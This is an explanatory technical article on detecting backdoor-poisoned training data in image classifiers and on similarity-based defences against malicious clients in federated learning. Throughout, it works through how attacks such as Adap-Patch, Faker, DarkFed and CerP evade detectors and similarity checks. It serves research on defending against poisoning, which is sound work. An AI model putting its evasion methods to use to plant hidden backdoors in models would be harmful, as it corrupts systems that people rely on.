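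Their detector found 95.8% of the WaNet samples anyway, and its false-positive rate rounded to zero. It takes the most unusual value from each feature map in every hidden layer and combines these values into one long description of the image. It then leaves out some of the last layers if they split the clean images by class, and looks for a compact cluster in what remains. The result is a strong counterexample to the idea that overlap makes triggered inputs undetectable, since most of the plots showed no clear gap and the detector used the same network.

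Combining layers can help because small differences add up. Suppose the two groups differ by 0.8 standard deviations in each of 25 independent Gaussian measurements. A single measurement gives an AUC of 0.71, and a plot of it would show heavy overlap. The best combination of all 25 separates the groups by $0.8\sqrt{25} = 4$ standard deviations and gives an AUC of 0.998. Measurements from different layers of a real network are not independent, so the gain would be smaller.

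### Gradients, retraining and a different kind of plot

A detector can also examine how the network uses its features. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, computed how much a slight increase in each channel's activation in a layer would change the score for an image's label. They compared the direction of this gradient with that of a known clean image from the same class. Two images with similar activations can have quite different gradients.

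Gradients at the penultimate layer can't distinguish triggered dogs from genuine trucks. The final layer's score for class $y$ is $w_y\cdot f + b_y$, where $f$ is the penultimate layer's feature vector and the weights $w_y$ are the same for every image. The gradient of this score with respect to $f$ is therefore $w_y$ for both groups. The useful gradients come from earlier layers, where they depend on the image.

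For Blend, the silhouette score was 0.49 for activations and 0.70 for activation gradients. For BadNets, the scores were 0.53 and 0.66. Each score is the highest across all convolutional layers. Computing it requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so a curator could not use it to pick the best layer. The detector that Yuan and colleagues built chooses its layer without this information, but it needs at least one clean image per class.

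A curator who has the dataset can also train a different network. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, changed the training objective to make the backdoor more conspicuous. Ordinary training reduces the loss $\mathcal{L}$ at the current weights $\theta$. Sharpness-aware minimisation reduces the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of them:

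$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon)$$

In their experiments, this made the neurons that respond most to the trigger respond even more strongly. The silhouette score rose from 0.19 to 0.32 for BadNets and from 0.28 to 0.54 for SSBA, whose trigger differs from image to image. They also used clean reference images to rescale the features so that directions in which clean images vary a lot count for less, which addresses the weakness of the top singular vector in the truck example.

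When 5% of the training set was poisoned with Adap-Blend, the combination raised the share of poisoned samples detected from 20.2% to 91.0% for Spectral Signatures and from 1.5% to 97.1% for Activation Clustering. Sometimes many clean images were flagged too. Activation Clustering flagged 7.6% of them, or about 3,600 clean images alongside 2,400 poisoned ones.

These results limit what an attacker can conclude from a feature plot. An attacker who poisons a dataset plots features from their own network, but the curator may train a different network that separates the same poisoned samples from clean ones.

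Another option is to change how the plot measures distance. *DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) uses a distance between images that depends on the classifier. The method follows a straight line from one image to the other, runs the classifier at each step, and adds up the changes in predicted probabilities. It then adds a weighted share of the ordinary distance and places the images on a plane with UMAP, a relative of t-SNE.

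Suppose the truck classifier confidently classifies a triggered dog and a genuine truck as "truck", but a blend of the two as "dog", because the patch has faded. Its prediction then changes twice along the line between the two images. Each complete change adds at least 0.83 to the distance before weighting, so the total is at least 1.67. Between two genuine trucks, the prediction may stay the same along the whole line and add almost nothing. Schulz and colleagues' method could therefore separate images whose penultimate-layer features overlap, depending on how the classifier labels the blends.

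### When overlap does protect the backdoor

Later detectors have had much more success against the adaptive attacks than the four detectors Qi and colleagues compared. But the later experiments used far more poisoned samples, as this table of CIFAR-10 results shows.

| Study | Poisoning rate | Attack | Detector | Poisoned samples found | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 0.3% | Adap-Blend | SCAn | 0.0% | 1.2% |
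| Zhang and colleagues | 5% | Adap-Blend | SCAn | 92.5% | 10.5% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10% | Adap-Blend | SCAn | 99.2% | 1.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10% | Adap-Blend | Activation gradients | 89.3% | 0.3% |
| Hou and colleagues | 10% | Adap-Patch | FLARE | 92.1% | 1.1% |

SCAn failed completely at a poisoning rate of 0.3% but found almost every poisoned sample at 10%. The three studies used different networks, so the poisoning rate may not explain the whole change. But Qi and colleagues had found that their attacks became much easier to detect with around 1,000 mislabelled samples, or 2% of the training set. So the success of FLARE and activation gradients at 10% doesn't show that either would find 150 poisoned samples among 50,000.

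Any detector has less evidence to use when few samples are poisoned. When only 0.1% of the training set was poisoned, Zhang and colleagues' detectors found less than 60% of the poisoned samples on average, even after sharpness-aware training. The average attack success rate was only 31.8%, so in many cases the backdoor was weak.

Adap-Patch is more worrying because it reached an ASR of 75.1% with 50 mislabelled samples, also 0.1% of the training set, and SPECTRE removed only 6.0% of them. The small number of samples alone doesn't explain the low removal rate, because SPECTRE removed 84.0% of Blend's samples and all of TaCT's when those attacks also used 50.

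Overlap can be more complete when the attacker controls the training as well as the data. Qi and colleagues say several earlier attacks of this kind made poisoned and clean samples completely indistinguishable in the latent space. Retraining is also less useful against such an attacker, because a user who buys a finished model may never see the poisoned data.

A detector can also fail when the groups are clearly separate. Yuan and colleagues found that Activation Clustering caught none of the BadNets samples at a poisoning rate of 10%, although the silhouette score was 0.53. They suspect that the high poisoning rate caused the failure. The poisoned samples would have made up about half of the target class, so a rule that removes the smaller cluster may not have had a clearly smaller one to remove. Yet Hou and colleagues reported that Activation Clustering caught 99.5% of BadNets samples on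 the same dataset at the same rate. Differences in the network or the implementation apparently reversed the result.

Detection rates can differ a lot between poisoned training samples and triggered inputs given to the finished model. Qi and colleagues tested Adap-Patch against STRIP, which lays other images over an input and checks whether the model's answer stays unusually certain. STRIP removed only 21.3% of the poisoned training samples. With the stronger trigger the attacker uses after training, it detected 99.0% of triggered test images, while flagging 10% of clean ones. A weaker trigger reduced detection to 35.0%, but it also reduced the ASR from 97.5% to 59.7%.

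## What do distance and angle between updates measure, and what values are normal?

A federated server has no images to inspect, so many defences look for malicious clients by comparing the updates that clients send. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (Wang, Hu and Zou, 2023) lists 24 such defences, of which 17 use cosine similarity, seven use Euclidean distance and six use update length. Attack papers report the same quantities as evidence that a malicious update is hidden, but readers need to know what values honest clients produce to interpret them.

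### Length, distance and angle

An update is a long list of numbers, one for each parameter. The norm of an update $u$ is its length, the Euclidean distance between two updates is the length of their difference, and cosine similarity compares their directions:

$$\|u\| = \sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}, \qquad \|u-v\| = \sqrt{\sum_k (u_k-v_k)^2}, \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine is 1 for updates that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. One identity links the three quantities:

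$$\|u-v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,\|u\|\,\|v\|\cos(u,v)$$

Suppose two updates each have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.1. The squared distance is 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.8, so the distance is 1.34. If one client triples its update, the squared distance becomes 1 + 9 − 0.6 = 9.4 and the distance rises to 3.07, while the cosine stays at 0.1.

Distance therefore depends on both length and direction, so a short update can seem close to every other update. An update of length 0.1 that points exactly opposite to a benign update of length 1 is only 1.1 away from it, which is less than the distance between two benign updates in the example.

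### Comparing updates or whole models

Some papers compute the cosine between clients' local models instead of between their updates. This makes almost all the clients look similar, because each local model is the same global model plus a comparatively small update.

Suppose the global model $\theta$ has length 100, and two clients return updates of length 1 that point in opposite directions, both perpendicular to $\theta$. The cosine between the updates is −1, the lowest possible, but the cosine between the local models is 9,999/10,001, or 0.9998. For the earlier pair of updates with a cosine of 0.1, the local models would have a cosine of 0.9999.

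More generally, if the updates are short compared with the global model and roughly perpendicular to it,

$$1-\cos(\theta+u,\ \theta+v) \approx \frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\,\|\theta\|^2}$$

The angle between whole models therefore mostly measures the Euclidean distance between the updates, and unlike the angle between updates, it changes when one update is tripled. Euclidean distance is the same for whole models as for updates, because the global model cancels when one local model is subtracted from the other.

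It isn't always clear whether a defence compares updates or whole models. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) uses cosine distance (one minus the cosine) because scaling up an update doesn't change its angle to the others. This is true of updates, which the paper's text describes, but its formula and algorithm use whole local models. *FLAIRS* (2023), which implements FLAME on programmable chips, computes the cosine from the difference between each local model and the global one. A paper that reports a similarity of 0.999 as evidence of stealth should therefore specify whether it compared updates or whole models.

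### Why unrelated updates are almost perpendicular

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In two dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.71, so two random vectors often point roughly the same way. For the 11 million parameters of a ResNet18, it is only 0.0003, because about half of the 11 million terms summed in the cosine's numerator are positive and half are negative, so they almost entirely cancel.

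A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular, but it is more than 300 standard deviations above the value expected by chance. Chance variation is larger in real training, because a small share of the parameters may account for most of an update's length. Even so, a cosine of 0.1 between two clients' updates would still usually mean that their training has much in common.

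The value also depends on what the update is compared with. Suppose that ten clients return ordinary updates of length 1, and every pair has a cosine of 0.10. Averaging the updates cancels much of what they don't share, so the average has a length of only 0.44. Each update has a cosine of 0.44 with this average, partly because the average includes the update itself. Its cosine with the average of the other nine updates is 0.22.

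### Five defences that use these measures

| Defence | What the server compares | Which updates it penalises | What it does to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Length with a limit | Long ones | Shortens them to the limit |
| Krum | Euclidean distance with the nearest other updates | Those far from their neighbours | Keeps only the update with the best score |
| FLAME | Angle between every pair, then length | Those outside the majority cluster, then long ones | Discards the first kind, shortens the second, and adds noise to the new global model |
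| FLTrust | Angle with the server's own update | Those that point away from it | Lowers their weight, to zero if the cosine is negative |
| FoolsGold | Angle between clients' updates, usually summed over rounds | Those too similar to another client's | Lowers their weight |

Norm clipping multiplies an update $u$ by $\min(1, S/\|u\|)$, where $S$ is the length limit. If $S$ is 1, an update of length 3 shrinks to length 1, and an update of length 0.8 stays the same. Wang, Hu and Zou describe a stricter version that discards long updates, and both versions ignore direction.

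Krum gives each update a score. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, state it as

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in \Gamma_i} \|u_j-u_i\|^2$$

where $\Gamma_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $u_i$, $n$ is the number of clients, and $f$ is the largest number of malicious clients that the server expects. The update with the lowest score becomes the new global update. (Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead.)

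Krum favours short updates. Suppose that nine of ten clients return benign updates of length 1 with pairwise cosines of 0.1, the tenth returns all zeros, and $f$ is 1. Each update's score is the sum of its seven smallest squared distances to the other updates. The zero update is at a squared distance of 1 from every other update, so it scores 7. A benign update scores 1 + 6 × 1.8 = 11.8, so Krum would choose the zero update because it has the lowest score.

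This may help explain why, in Yang and colleagues' experiment, Multi-Krum accepted the malicious client more often than benign ones. Their attack ties the length of the malicious update to the length of the previous global update, which is usually shorter than a single client's update because it is an average.

FLAME computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates and looks for one dense cluster that contains more than half the clients. It discards every update outside the cluster. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length of all the updates in that round, averages them and adds random noise to the result.

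In each round of FLTrust, the server computes its own update $u_0$ by training on a trusted dataset, which can have fewer than 100 examples. Client $i$, whose update is $u_i$, receives the trust score $\max(0, \cos(u_i, u_0))$. The server rescales every client's update to the length of $u_0$ and averages them, using the trust scores as weights. An update with a cosine of 0.3 therefore counts three times as much as one with a cosine of 0.1, however similar the clients' updates are to one another.

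*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) presents FoolsGold, a defence against sybils, which are multiple clients controlled by one attacker. Because sybils work towards the same goal, their updates tend to be more alike than those of honest clients with different data. FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over the rounds and finds the highest cosine similarity between that total and any other client's total. The client's initial weight is one minus this value.

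Suppose that two sybils have a cosine of 0.95 with each other, while an honest client's highest cosine is 0.2. The initial weights are 0.05 for each sybil and 0.8 for the honest client. FoolsGold rescales them so that the largest is 1, which gives 0.06 and 1. A final step pushes the values towards 0 or 1, which leaves the sybils with no weight.

### When more similarity is more suspicious

A high similarity score doesn't indicate stealth in general. FLAME penalises updates that differ from the majority, while FoolsGold penalises updates that are too similar to another client's. FoolsGold would easily detect four sybils that send nearly identical updates. If each sybil's update differed from all the others, FoolsGold would not detect them, but FLAME would be more likely to discard their updates.

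Similarity between malicious clients can help the attacker. Krum scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbours, and a sybil's nearest neighbours may be other sybils. Fung and colleagues tested Multi-Krum on handwritten digits, with each honest client holding images of a single digit. The honest updates varied more than the malicious ones, and Multi-Krum removed honest clients even though the server knew the exact number of sybils.

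FoolsGold has the opposite weakness. It did worst against a single malicious client, which has no other attacker to resemble. It can also penalise honest clients that happen to have similar data, as when it treated an honest client as a lone attacker's accomplice in one of Fung and colleagues' experiments. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also warns of these false positives.

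Defences for language models rely on the same quantities. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, May 2026) studies clients that jointly adapt a pretrained language model by training small added matrices. The attack aims to lower the model's accuracy rather than plant a backdoor, but the assumed server would check for backdoors in much the same way. It rejects an update if its Euclidean distance from the global update exceeds one threshold or its total cosine similarity to the other updates exceeds another. A malicious client that copied the direction of the global update would do well on the first test but might fail the second.

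An attack can also pass a similarity check and still fail against the whole defence. Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on network traffic from smart-home devices, with 80 malicious clients among 200. The malicious clients poisoned different shares of their data, which filled the gap between malicious and benign updates. None of the models that the filter discarded were malicious, and only 33% of those it accepted were benign. These figures are consistent with the filter keeping all 80 malicious models and discarding 80 of the 120 benign ones. The attack succeeded every time against the filter alone, but never when clipping and noise were added.

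Nguyen and colleagues report that another team claimed to bypass FLAME after implementing only its clustering step. That team later corrected the claim. The experiment showed that the updates passed the clustering step, but not that the backdoor would survive FLAME's other two steps.

### The spread among benign clients

Whether a value is suspicious depends on how much benign clients differ. Suppose a malicious update has an average cosine of 0.05 with the other updates, while benign updates average 0.10. If the benign values have a standard deviation of 0.01, the malicious one lies five standard deviations below the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.05, it lies only one below. Assuming normal distributions with equal spread, a detector that used the average cosine would have an AUC of 0.9998 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. If a paper reports only the two averages, readers can't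 tell these cases apart.

Non-IID data is the most common reason for a wide spread among updates. A client with mostly dog images and a client with mostly truck images send updates that point in different directions, even though both are honest.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, measured the length of updates on CIFAR-10, with the images divided among 100 clients. They used a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.3, which gives most clients a very uneven mix of classes. Ten random clients took part in each round. One of the 100 was malicious and used a small pixel pattern as its trigger. Averaged over the rounds, its updates were slightly shorter than those of most benign clients, so a defence that looks for unusually long updates would have flagged many benign clients before the malicious one.

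Li, Gu and colleagues also counted how often detection methods misjudged each benign client, and found that clients with longer and more variable updates were misjudged more often. The malicious client had an ordinary amount of data and an ordinary mix of classes, so an unusual dataset doesn't explain why it blended in. Still, this was one client with one kind of trigger, and they used the result to motivate their own defence, which doesn't rely on similarity. They also show that the malicious models lay in an unremarkable part of a two-dimensional PCA plot, but this is weaker evidence because models that look close in two dimensions can be far apart in the others.

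Nguyen and colleagues varied how uneven the data was by assigning each client one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and increasing the share of its images that came from that class. FLAME's filter identified the malicious models when the data was fairly even, but not when it was very uneven. The backdoor failed in all cases, which again shows how much FLAME depends on its other two steps.

Uneven data can make FoolsGold work better, because honest clients then have less in common and sybils stand out more. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, FoolsGold stopped an attack on a model that predicts words from Reddit posts, where every client is a different user, but the same attack succeeded completely on CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference to the data. Fung and colleagues found that the data mattered less. With five sybils and ten honest clients, the attack rate stayed below 1% as they varied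 the data from one class per client to an even mix for everyone. The two papers used different attacks, which may explain the disagreement.

Some defences try to reduce the spread among benign updates. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the honest clients' training objective that keeps their features close to the global model's in direction and size. This should make benign updates more alike and the same malicious update easier to notice. An attack that looked well hidden among ordinary benign updates might not be hidden among these.

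### Noise added for privacy

Differentially private training limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example. Each client typically limits the size of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise before sending the result to the server. In *Your Privacy My Cloak* (June 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues examined how this affects the distances and angles between updates. They grouped pairs of clients into three types: two attackers, an attacker and a benign client, and two benign clients.

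Without noise, the three types of pair were clearly different. Pairs of attackers had the highest cosines and smallest distances, mixed pairs had the lowest cosines and largest distances, and benign pairs were in between. When all the clients added noise, the cosines were all near zero, and the distances became large and overlapped.

Suppose that two attackers' updates have a cosine of 0.9, two benign updates have a cosine of 0.1, and every client adds independent noise 50 times as long as its update. The expected dot product of each pair stays the same, but the squared lengths grow by a factor of about 2,501. The expected cosines therefore fall to 0.9/2,501 = 0.00036 and 0.1/2,501 = 0.00004. With 11 million parameters, the noise gives each cosine a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so the two expected values are only about one standard deviation apart. A detector that used the cosine of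 one pair in one round would have an AUC of about 0.77.

The overlap applies to a single round. If the server added up the same clients' updates over 50 rounds, and those clients kept pushing the model in the same directions, the shared part would grow 50-fold but the noise only about sevenfold. The expected cosines would rise to about 0.018 and 0.002, a gap of about 50 standard deviations. An update history like FoolsGold's could therefore reveal attackers that a one-round comparison would miss, although clients in real systems may not take part often enough.

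Li, Wang and colleagues also measured how many updates each defence kept. In one comparison on handwritten digits, 6 of the 30 clients in each round were malicious.

| Defence | Attackers add noise: malicious kept | Attackers add noise: benign kept | Attackers skip noise: malicious kept | Attackers skip noise: benign kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 37% | 59% | 2% | 70% |
| Multi-Krum | 36% | 57% | 98% | 42% |

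When attackers skipped the noise, FLAME removed nearly all their updates. Benign cosines were close to zero, so the high cosine between noise-free attackers stood out. Multi-Krum kept almost all of the malicious updates, probably because updates without noise are shorter and closer together. The malicious updates were clearly different from the benign ones in both cases, and whether the server rejected them depended only on whether its defence treated similar updates as suspicious or trustworthy.

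When attackers added noise, FLAME still rejected 63% of malicious updates (its true-positive rate) and 41% of benign ones (its false-positive rate). The difference, an advantage of 0.22, is too small for a useful defence, but it shows that malicious updates could still be partly distinguished from benign ones.

The noise also weakens the attack, especially when there are few attackers. With two malicious clients and no defence, the ASR was 88.9% when they skipped the noise and 40.9% when they added it. Reports of similarity in a private system should therefore include the ASR from the same runs.

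### Late in training

The normal values also change as training proceeds. Clients make smaller changes to the model as it comes to fit their data. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average length of benign updates fell over the rounds on three datasets, which is why FLAME sets a new clipping limit each round.

*Secure-CHG* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that similarity-based defences fail late in training. It assumes that benign updates eventually become random noise around zero, and that the attacker keeps malicious updates equally short. The average update is then close to zero and its direction is determined by the noise, so its cosine with a client's update no longer shows whether that update is similar to the others. Distance doesn't help either, because if benign updates have length $r$ and unrelated directions, any two of them are about $1.41r$ apart, and so are a benign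 update and a malicious one of the same length.

If updates are unrelated and equally long, their cosine with the average can't separate benign from malicious ones, because every client gets nearly the same score. With ten such updates, each has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{10} = 0.32$ with the average of all ten, and with millions of parameters this value hardly varies. Che and colleagues' argument is broadly sound, but they conclude that about half of all updates, benign or malicious, would have a negative cosine. Almost none would, because their average includes the update being tested. Half would be negative only if the server compared each update with the average of the others.

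The difficulty is that benign clients no longer share a direction, not that their updates are short. If every update shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the cosines stay the same and the distances keep their order, so Krum would choose the same client. A defence with a fixed threshold could fail, but one that compares clients within a round would not.

That loss can even make some attackers easier to detect. If benign cosines are all close to zero, two malicious clients with a cosine of 0.1 stand out. Che and colleagues' argument covers only attackers whose updates resemble independent noise.

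As evidence, Che and colleagues ran Multi-Krum with 20% malicious clients that relabelled cats as dogs. The defence held for about 20 rounds, but the ASR averaged 42% over the next 30. They infer that nearly half the malicious updates escaped detection, but the ASR measures how many inputs are misclassified, not how many malicious updates are accepted. A few accepted updates could produce a high ASR, and the effects of earlier ones may build up. The experiment shows that Multi-Krum failed late in training, but not that the distances had become uninformative.

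Zhang, Yu and colleagues agree that differences in length fade as the model converges but argue that direction remains useful. Their defence uses each update's average cosine similarity with the other updates. Both papers may be right about their own systems, since Zhang, Yu and colleagues also change local training to keep benign updates aligned.

### Reporting a similarity figure

A similarity value is informative only alongside the full distribution of benign values from the same round. An average over all rounds can hide an obvious difference. For example, if benign updates have length 1 in the first half of the rounds and 0.2 in the second half, while malicious updates always have length 0.6, both groups average 0.6. But the malicious updates are shorter than the benign ones in the first half and three times as long in the second.

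Ranks within each round avoid this problem. If a malicious update were distributed like the nine benign updates in its round, it would be the furthest from the others in about one round in ten, or five out of 50. Being furthest in 30 rounds, or in none, would clearly indicate a difference. A client with unusual data might show the same pattern without a backdoor, so researchers should also train the malicious client on the same data without the trigger and compare its two updates.

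The figures should also include pairs of malicious clients. With 6 malicious clients among 30, there are 435 pairs: 276 of two benign clients, 144 of one benign and one malicious client, and only 15 of two malicious clients. If the malicious pairs have a cosine of 0.9 and all the others 0.1, the average over all pairs is 0.13. This average looks harmless, although the 15 pairs would be easy to find. Plots such as FTA's leave these pairs out because they compare malicious updates only with benign ones. When only one malicious client takes part in each round, researchers can compare its updates across rounds.

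### When the server cannot see the updates

All these comparisons require the server to have access to each client's update. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects clients' privacy, reveals only the total. In a simple version, two clients with updates 3 and 5 share a secret random number $r$ and send $3+r$ and $5-r$. The server can add these to get 8, but it can't recover either update, so it can't compute their lengths or the angle between them.

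Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the total of the clients' updates. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that this disables most backdoor defences but leaves the backdoor intact, because the total still contains the malicious update. Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold requires a system without secure aggregation. With secure aggregation, the server cannot see a malicious update, whatever its cosine similarity, so it could not perform the check that a plot of similarities describes.

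A system with more than one server can compare updates while keeping them private. Nguyen and colleagues built a version of FLAME in which each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends them to two servers that must not collude. Neither server can read an update, but together they can compute the distances, cluster the clients and clip the updates that remain. These calculations require a lot of computation, so this version uses a simpler clustering algorithm than ordinary FLAME. The two versions could therefore give different results for the same update.

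## Can an update with normal distance and angle still carry a backdoor?

An update can carry a backdoor even when its length, its distance from benign updates and its angle to them are all normal. Each of these measures reduces millions of numbers to one, so very different updates can share the same value. A malicious client can also train its update to keep these values normal. Such an update may still leave traces that these measures miss, and some recent detectors look for them.

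### Many updates, one value

Wang and colleagues, in *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, explain the problem in two dimensions. Reflecting a client's vector across the line through a reference vector, such as an update that the server computed itself, produces a vector with the same length, the same angle to the reference and the same distance from it, but a different direction.

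On a plane, only these two vectors share all three values. In three dimensions, the vectors that share them form a circle. With a million parameters, fixing the length and the angle still leaves 999,998 dimensions in which the update can vary. Comparing the update with those of more clients helps very little, because each extra comparison removes only one dimension. Fixing the update's length and its cosines with nine other updates still leaves 999,990 dimensions.

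How much two such updates can differ depends on their cosine with the reference. If both have a cosine of 0.98 with it, the cosine between them is at least 0.92. If both have a cosine of 0.1, which would be ordinary for two benign clients, the cosine between them can be as low as −0.98, meaning they point in almost opposite directions. The check therefore constrains an update least when benign updates are least similar to each other.

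Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that a malicious client can multiply the parameters of its honestly trained model by positive factors, not all equal to 1, and still get an acceptable similarity score. The short proof relies on the similarity equations having many solutions when there are many parameters. They acknowledge that it shows only that a different model can pass, not that this model does harm. Their attack, Faker, therefore searches among the acceptable models for one that lies far from the honest one.

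Most of the experiments with Faker concern untargeted poisoning, which aims to ruin the model's overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with 20 malicious clients among 100, Faker raised the error rate under norm clipping from 52% to 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Two earlier attacks raised it only to 54% and 55%. The defence accepted Faker's updates in every round, so very harmful updates can pass a check on length. But this attack is not hidden the way a backdoor needs to be, because anyone who tried the finished model on ordinary images would notice the damage.

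The test of Faker on backdoors is only preliminary. Under FLAME on CIFAR-10, the version of Faker adapted for backdoors reduced accuracy on the targeted task from 44% to 26%, and on the main task from 57% to 51%. An existing attack had almost the same effect, reducing them to 28% and 49%. Lower accuracy on the targeted task means that the model gave more wrong answers, but not necessarily the answer the attacker chose, so these figures are not attack success rates.

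### A hundred changed coordinates in a million

A small calculation shows how little a large local change can affect the usual measures. Suppose that a benign update has a million coordinates, each equal to 0.001 or −0.001. Its length is

$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001^2} = 1.$$

If we now add 0.02 to 100 of the coordinates, half of them positive and half negative, the added vector has length $\sqrt{100 \times 0.02^2} = 0.2$. It is perpendicular to the original update because the positive and negative products cancel. The changed update therefore has length $\sqrt{1 + 0.04} \approx 1.02$, and its cosine with the original is $1/1.02 \approx 0.98$.

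The table compares the two versions. The other benign update has length 1, a cosine of 0.1 with the original, and negligible overlap with the change.

| Quantity | Original update | Changed update |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Cosine with another benign update | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Distance from another benign update | 1.34 | 1.36 |
| Length of one layer with 5,000 coordinates, including all 100 changed ones | 0.07 | 0.21 |
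| Largest coordinate, ignoring sign | 0.001 | 0.021 |

Each of the 100 coordinates moved by 20 times its usual size, but the first three rows hardly changed. Benign updates usually differ in length by far more than 2%, so norm clipping, Krum and FLAME would be unlikely to treat the changed update differently.

Other checks would easily detect the change. If the changes were all in one layer, a server that measured each layer separately would find that layer's update three times as long as usual. If they were spread over the whole network, this check would fail too, but a check on the largest coordinate would still work. A coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value across clients for each parameter, would remove most of the change without identifying the client.

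These checks are harder to use on real updates, whose coordinates differ greatly in size. An honest client with unusual data may also send an update with a few very large coordinates.

### Size and function

The calculation doesn't show what the 100 changes do. Suppose they all affect final-layer weights for the class "truck", and the corresponding features equal 5 when the patch is present and 0 otherwise. The patch then adds 100 × 0.02 × 5 = 10 points to the truck score. In the earlier example, a photograph of a dog scored 8 points higher for "dog" than for "truck", so the patch would change the answer. If those features are always 0, changes of the same size have no effect.

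Large changes to a network's parameters can also be harmless. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input when this is positive and 0 otherwise. If a client multiplies such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, the parameters move a long way but the network gives the same answers as before.

It is much easier to make a small change with no effect than one that works as a backdoor. In *MARS*, Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors that changed only part of a ResNet-18. When malicious clients changed only the final layer, the ASR under plain averaging was 9.9%, about what a clean model would score, because the test included images already in the target class. Changing one block of convolutional layers as well raised the ASR to 12.4%, and changing two, three and four blocks raised it to 56.6%, 91.5% and 96.2%.

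Wan and colleagues suggest that the final layer could do little alone because the earlier layers produced nearly the same features with and without the trigger. The assumption that some features respond strongly to the patch therefore matters. The calculation shows that an update with normal distance and angle can still contain a harmful change, but experiments are needed to show whether such a change can produce a working backdoor.

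Even if the server accepts a malicious update, averaging can weaken it so much that the resulting model has no working backdoor. If the server averages ten equally weighted updates, the 10 points in the example shrink to 1. In *DarkFed*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested two existing attacks against norm clipping. Both had an ASR of about 98% when 20% of the clients were malicious, but only about 0.5% when 1% were.

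### Checking a random part of the update

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called similarity of partial parameters (SPP). After all the clients have sent their models, the server computes the similarity on only a random subset of the parameters, and it picks a different subset in each round. A malicious client can balance its changes so that the whole model has a normal score, but it can't know which parameters the server will check.

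In their experiments, the server checked about half of the parameters. On CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, SPP reduced the error rate under norm clipping from 90% to 52%, the same as without an attack. They also compared SPP, which uses no clean data, with a defence that tests every client's model on clean data and rejects models with unusual error rates. The two had identical error rates in all 54 combinations of defence, dataset and share of attackers, which would make sense if both removed exactly the poisoned models.

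SPP assumes that the server can inspect individual models, which secure aggregation would prevent, and that the attacker cannot predict which parameters will be selected. Its most doubtful assumption is that the score on the selected parameters differs noticeably from the score on the whole model.

Using a random half of the coordinates roughly halves every sum in the formula for cosine similarity. The factors of one half cancel, so the cosine stays about the same. In the example, the server would select about 500,000 of the million coordinates, including about 50 of the 100 changed ones, and the cosine between the original and changed updates would still be about 0.98. Lengths and distances would shrink by about 29% for both benign and malicious updates.

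SPP's success against Faker is hard to explain by random selection alone. Faker mostly rescaled one layer by one factor and the remaining layers by another, so a random half of the parameters would contain both groups in nearly their original proportions. A sample can differ more from the whole if a few large parameters dominate the score or if the server selects complete layers. SPP's results against Faker are therefore weak evidence that it would detect a sparse backdoor.

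### When the measure becomes a training target

A malicious client can train its update to look normal. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) points out that the client controls its own training and can include the server's measure in its objective. Training then rewards accuracy on both ordinary and triggered inputs, and penalises whatever the server would consider abnormal. The resulting models evaded several detectors, including ones that measured the cosine similarity between a submitted model and the global model.

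Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which detector the server uses. They also argue that the design of federated learning makes evasion easier, because learning from clients with unusual data requires the server to accept models that differ considerably from one another.

DarkFed, by Li and colleagues, applies the same idea to several measures at once. It trains malicious updates to resemble benign ones in length and direction, and to avoid resembling one another too closely. These are the main properties that norm clipping, FLAME and FoolsGold check.

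If an ordinary malicious update has a cosine typical of benign updates, this is some evidence that the backdoor disturbs the parameters very little. If the attacker trained the update to have that cosine, the same result mainly confirms that the training worked. It is little evidence that the update would evade a detector that measures something else, because the training did not aim to make other quantities look normal.

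Wan and colleagues' tests of the CerP attack show how much the result depends on the detector. CerP limits the Euclidean distance between malicious and benign updates and makes the malicious updates less similar to one another. On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold detected none of the malicious updates, while Multi-Krum, which uses Euclidean distance, detected all of them and rejected no benign ones. An attack can therefore include a measure in its training objective and still fail against a defence that uses that measure, so researchers have to test the defence itself.

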